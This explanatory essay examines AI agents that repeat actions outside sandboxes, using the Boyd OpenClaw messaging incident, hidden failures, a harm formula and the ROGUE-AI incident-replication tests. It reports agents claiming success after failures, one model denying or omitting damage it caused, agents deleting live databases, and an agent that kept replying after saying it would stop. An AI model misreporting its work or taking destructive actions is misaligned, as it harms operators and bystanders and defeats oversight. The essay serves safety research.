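Details can change as news stories are retold. Bloomberg Law published Boyd's story, *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), on February 4, and The Star republished it a day later. Both versions say the 500 messages went to Boyd and his wife, and mention the random contacts separately.

The website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC then reposted *OpenClaw AI agent goes rogue, spamming users after iMessage access granted* from another site. In this version, the 500 messages went to Boyd, his wife and people on their contact list. The original doesn't specify how many messages the contacts received or whether the 500 includes them.

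*AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents by the software vendor Oso, also says in its heading that the contacts were among the recipients of the 500 messages. It adds that Boyd gave the agent access to iMessage to automate the digest, but in the original, the digest was already arriving by email before he gave that access. Oso's version therefore suggests that the cause was a scheduled job, whereas the original leaves open whether the agent was answering incoming messages.

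These four pages describe one incident, but anyone counting search results would get four, and the small differences could make the retellings look like independent confirmation. Boyd's name makes them easy to match. The $47,000 bill that freeCodeCamp describes is harder to match with other reports, because freeCodeCamp was also retelling the story. Without the first account, nobody can tell whether another article about a $47,000 loop describes the same event. The story shouldn't count as a confirmed incident unless someone can trace it to the person who paid or to the bill.

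### Which incidents stay hidden

Duplicates go uncounted partly because agents often report success after making them. Agents in LIMBO usually did this, and most runs with a wrong result in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* also ended with a claim of success. An operator who relies on such reports won't know there is an incident to submit to a database.

Even when people notice a problem, the evidence often stays private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that current incident reporting relies too heavily on public information. That information leaves out the agent's reasoning and browser history, which could show why the agent acted as it did. For a repeated action, the harness's record of tool calls is at least as important, because it shows whether the model called the tool twice or the software beneath it retried the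 first call. Companies have good reasons not to publish these records, which can contain customers' names and messages.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is a rare, careful account of failures in one operator's system. Wu runs an OpenClaw-based assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs and documented 22 initially unnoticed failures between April 9 and June 2, 2026, or about one every two and a half days. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, even though the system had more than 4,000 automated tests. A person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures.

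The failures in Wu's study generally didn't involve repetition. In one, the assistant turned an error message into a false report of a crisis at Hugging Face. The study covers one system and leaves out failures nobody had discovered yet. But if people find most hidden failures by reading the output, duplicate emails to customers are particularly likely to go unreported, because only the customer sees the second copy, and most people who receive an email twice delete one.

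Some incidents may also go unreported because the customer gets a refund. The refunds in the DN42 and Google cases are public because people wrote about them online. A customer who is refunded after a private complaint has less reason to write about it, and the company has no obvious reason to publicize the refund. How often this happens is unknown.

Some publicized incidents are also questionable. Many retellings come from companies that sell spending limits, permission systems or dispute services, and frightening stories help them sell. Lists of runaway agents can also include large bills that had another cause. For example, attackers with stolen keys ran up the $14,000 bill at the three-person agency, and the $30,141 Bedrock invoice came with no evidence of a loop.

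Readers can check some of these accounts, and a commercial interest doesn't make an account false. Khan also presents a tool for limiting agents' budgets, but the catalogue names the public report behind each case. A vendor's summary with no link, date or name is much weaker evidence.

Overcounting mostly affects runaway repetition, because a large bill or 500 messages makes a good story. Readers can correct much of it by tracing each story to its first account and checking the cause. Undercounting is harder to correct, because nobody can recover an incident that left no public record. Undercounting probably affects duplicates most, so they likely seem rarer relative to runaways than they are.

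Better reports would help with both problems. Wu recommends recording how long a failure stayed hidden and who noticed it. Reports of repeated actions should also include the number of executions, whether they were identical, and what ended them. Boyd's story gives an approximate number of messages, and the version on MEXC's website adds that he shut the agent down, but it isn't clear whether the messages were identical.

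Even good reports wouldn't provide the number of runs, but the services that agents use could supply something close to it. A payment company already detects every request that reuses an idempotency key, and could publish how many repeats it blocked per million charges. That would measure attempted duplicates. To estimate completed ones, it could take a random sample of payments made by agents and ask the customers whether any were unintended repeats.

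## Why repetition becomes a safety problem outside the sandbox

An accurate count of repeated payments would show how often agents make this mistake, but not how much damage it does. One repeated call may cost the agent's operator a few cents, while another may affect someone who has never heard of the agent. The seriousness of repetition depends partly on whether it endangers other people or is just an engineering fault.

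### Reliability or safety

One view is that repetition is an ordinary reliability problem with known remedies. Li comes close to this view, noting that engineers of networked systems long ago settled on remedies that belong in a service's interface, such as idempotency keys and a way to look up the outcome of an earlier request. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), a book chapter, treats runaways similarly. It describes reliability as keeping failures within bounds rather than avoiding them altogether, and it recommends budgets and termination rules to prevent endless chains of tool calls.

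The evidence for this view is good. Idempotency keys prevented most of Li's duplicates without any change to the models, and a fixed limit ends a loop. Both are available now, whereas nobody knows how to train a model that never misreads a result. People who regard repetition as a mysterious flaw in AI might overlook these simple fixes.

One argument for treating repetition as a safety problem is that it can harm people who never chose to run the agent, sometimes permanently. Natalie Shapira and colleagues argue in *Agents of Chaos* that autonomy and access create new kinds of risk because small mistakes can grow into irreversible actions. They also ask, without answering, who is responsible when an agent harms someone other than its owner. The argument is persuasive because the person who could prevent the harm often isn't the one who suffers it. Chris Boyd, for example, could have limited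 his agent's messages, but the contacts who received them had no way to do so.

These researchers weren't answering each other, but each side has a good reply. An engineer could reply that aircraft also endanger people who had no part in designing them, and that the industry protects those people through reliability engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) supports the comparison. It finds that AI safety research on robustness and predictability closely mirrors the concerns of aviation and nuclear power. A defender of the safety view could reply that a remedy protects nobody until someone installs it, and Li agrees that agents don't get these remedies by default. Regulators require airlines to use their safeguards, but anyone can connect an agent to a mailbox without any.

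The engineers seem right about the remedies, and the safety view explains why operators alone shouldn't decide whether to use them. An operator can reasonably skip a safeguard when the only risk is a $50 bill, but that choice is much harder to defend if the agent can email a thousand strangers.

### Side effects in earlier research

Safety researchers were discussing unintended changes to the world well before AI agents had email accounts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists negative side effects among five practical research problems. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, because its goal gives the vase no value.

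"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, but impact is hard to measure. If designers penalize a robot for every difference from a room's starting state, it will also resist changes made by other people. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. Measuring how much control the robot has doesn't work either, because a button that cuts power to a million homes offers only one yes-or-no choice and so counts as very little control.

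*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test inspired by Sokoban, a puzzle game where a player can push a box into a corner but can't pull it back out. By 2020, there was enough research on the subject for an overview, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020).

Repetition doesn't quite fit this research. Breaking the vase is unrelated to the robot's task, but sending a second invoice is the task itself, done once too often, so a rule against unrelated changes would allow it. An impact budget fits better. A limit of 50 emails an hour is a crude version, and emails are easy to count. But like the measure of control, a count of actions doesn't show how much each one matters.

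Amodei and colleagues also wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for the real aim, avoiding harm to other people's interests. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it.

### Five differences, tested

Outside a sandbox, the effects of an agent's actions outlast the process, and nobody can reset them. Even a correction may not repair all the harm. For example, refunding an extra charge doesn't undo an overdraft it caused in the meantime.

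Real actions also affect third parties, whereas the customers in a sandbox are only rows in a database. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, a coding agent mistakenly deleted all the live data of PocketOS, a platform for managing rentals. The resulting 30-hour outage disrupted the businesses that used the platform. The agent wasn't repeating an action, but a repeated action could affect an operator's customers in the same way. Not every loop affects third parties, since most of the runaway bills went to the operators.

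A repeated action may succeed every time without producing an error that would alert anyone. Many programs stop after several failures in a row, but an agent that sends 300 emails can receive 300 confirmations. Simulated services return confirmations too, but LIMBO's grader checks every effect, whereas a busy operator outside the sandbox may read only the agent's report.

Repeated calls can also do damage in total even when each one is permitted, as with the second shirt that fit within the customer's limit. Knight Capital's unwanted trades averaged only about 100 shares each. A sandbox test that examines calls one at a time will miss this problem, so the remedy in both testing and live use is to check totals.

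Finally, outside systems react to repeats, and a sandbox can reproduce only the reactions its designer thought of. This is probably the hardest difference to remove by building a better sandbox. Refusing further requests can help, but it can also make things worse. GitHub's refusals led Bob's script to post more comments, and OneDev's refusals kept its comment loop going. A mail provider might respond to a flood of email by blocking the sender, which would stop genuine invoices too.

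### How much damage a loop can do

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the damage:

harm = actions per hour × hours until stopped × harm per action

If an agent sends an unwanted email every five seconds, or 720 an hour, and nobody stops it for six hours, it sends 4,320 emails. If each one wastes ten seconds of someone's time, together they waste 12 hours. With a limit of 50 emails an hour, the agent would send 300 and waste 50 minutes.

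Other safeguards change other terms:

| Safeguard | Term it changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4,320 emails |
| Limit of 50 emails an hour | Actions per hour | 300 emails |
| Automatic stop after ten minutes | Hours until stopped | 120 emails |
| Limit of 20 emails per run | Hours until stopped | 20 emails in under two minutes |
| Only the owner's address permitted | Harm per action | Up to 4,320 emails, none to strangers |
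| The same idempotency key on every repeat | Harm per action, which falls to zero after the first | One email |

The last row applies only if the agent keeps repeating the same email and the mail service honors keys.

Combining safeguards can help less than the formula suggests. An hourly limit of 50 emails usually lets an agent send all 50 at once. At one email every five seconds, that takes just over four minutes, so an automatic stop after ten minutes would still leave 50 unwanted emails, although the formula gives about eight. To get close to eight, the harness would have to space the emails 72 seconds apart.

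The time until someone stops the agent is the hardest factor to control. Summer Yue was watching when her stop messages failed, and many operators are asleep or at work when a loop starts. An agent's promise to stop isn't reliable either. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute incoming messages. A rate limit works even when nobody is watching, so it makes sense to set one before leaving an agent unattended.

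### When harm per action changes

The formula treats every action as equally harmful. A more general version adds up the harm of each action separately:

harm = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of actions, and *h*₁ is the harm done by the first. The simple formula is correct only if every action does the same amount of harm or if the user can estimate the average harm per action.

The first deletion may do all the damage. The PocketOS agent needed nine seconds, enough time for two actions at the pace in the email example. A limit of 50 actions an hour would not have helped, but denying the agent permission to delete the backups would have.

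Harm can also increase suddenly at a threshold. In another test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher sent an agent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. The earlier emails only used up storage, but after about ten the mail server stopped working. A limit of five emails an hour would only have delayed the failure, because the stored files would have kept accumulating, so this server needed a limit on total storage.

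When an agent repeatedly messages the same person, each additional message may do less harm. Someone who has received 299 copies of an email has probably muted the sender, so the 300th does little extra harm. But if the agent sends one email to each of 300 strangers, the last recipient is as annoyed as the first. An operator therefore needs to know whom the actions affect as well as how many there are.

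### Why an average hides runaways

The formula describes a loop that has already started, so expected harm also depends on how often loops start. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine probability and severity in the same way. Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

A violation means breaking a constraint, such as a requirement to charge the correct amount. Rabanser and colleagues count safety, in the narrow sense of limiting how bad failures are, as one of four parts of reliability, so in their framework a safety problem is also a reliability problem. The other parts are consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which includes knowing when a failure is likely.

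They nevertheless leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 runs away and sends 4,320 emails. That averages 0.43 unwanted emails per run, the same average as an agent that sends one duplicate in 43% of its runs. A developer would notice the second agent's problem within a few tests, but the first agent would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without a runaway.

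Their scores could still miss repetition. The safety score counts only the most severe violation in each task, so 500 unwanted messages could score the same as one, unless the language model that judges severity rates the 500 as worse. The score for coping with faults compares task success with and without faults, so an agent that retries without checking whether its first attempt worked can still score well if the grader doesn't detect the duplicate.

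Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose. Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke far fewer constraints in a customer-service test, where incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The researchers recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful if a person checks its work but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

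### Real incidents rebuilt as tests

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that tests whether current agents repeat the mistakes in incident reports. The team collected 253 reports and used language models to turn 96 of the incidents into 108 offline tests. Each test includes a hazard to which the report attributes the incident, and nearly all have a control version meant to be the same except that it lacks the hazard.

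One test recreates a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. The agent being tested has to fix a bug in a project whose tests wipe the live data. In the control version, those tests use a temporary database. A program then checks whether the data survived. This check is more reliable than the agent's own report, because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

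Five current models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm, but it doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, where most tasks contain no such hazard. Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the tests, but in the main runs the five models reproduced it in only 57 of the 108. Reproducing it in the others took older or weaker models, or changes to the tests. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the tests, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five.

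Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models explained 2%, so changing an agent's surroundings may reduce harm more than changing its model.

Among the 72 reported incidents that caused harm in the real world, 62 involved no attacker. Wang and colleagues emphasize that accidents also caused more harm in the tests than prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The comparison with all attacks is less clear:

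| Model | Harm without an attacker | Harm from untrusted instructions | Harm from all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 37% |

Accidents did more harm than attacks as a whole for only two of the five models. Malicious tools that users had installed account for much of the difference. ROGUE-AI gives developers a good reason to test for accidents, but it doesn't show that accidents are generally worse than attacks.

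ROGUE-AI provides little evidence about repetition. Wang and colleagues have no label for it, so they don't count such cases. Their closest label, for a recovery from an error that grows into the harm, covers two of the 199 incidents eligible for testing. Of the 15 tests they discuss by name, only one, in which an assistant repeatedly queries a booking service, is clearly about repetition. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in that test's three main sessions or 30 further ones. It also did none in 33 sessions of a test based on an inbox deletion like Yue's, which involved a loop but no duplicates. Sessions end after 10 to 26 turns, so an agent that sent one email per turn could never reach 4,320.

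### What user confirmation can do

Wang and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which a simulated user had to approve actions. None of the five models did harm in its 27 sessions with this safeguard. That is encouraging, but a model with a true harm rate of 10% would still do no harm in 27 sessions about 6% of the time. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a safeguard. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation, but the two sets of sessions came from different mixes of tests.

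The simulated user approved only actions that the task required and never got tired. A real person may find repeated actions harder to judge, because a second copy of an invoice looks as legitimate as the first. The approval request should therefore show what the agent has already done, such as sending the customer the same invoice two minutes ago.

Warning the model about the hazard might help. In another ROGUE-AI experiment, a note after each tool result named the hazard and its consequence. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, while the other four models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. With a neutral note, all five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Such warnings would need a separate test on repeated actions.

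Confirmation also slows an agent to the speed of the person approving its actions. That is reasonable for an occasional payment or deletion, but someone who has to approve 200 invoices one by one will probably stop reading them. A better design would let the person approve the customer list once and have the harness enforce a limit of one invoice per customer.
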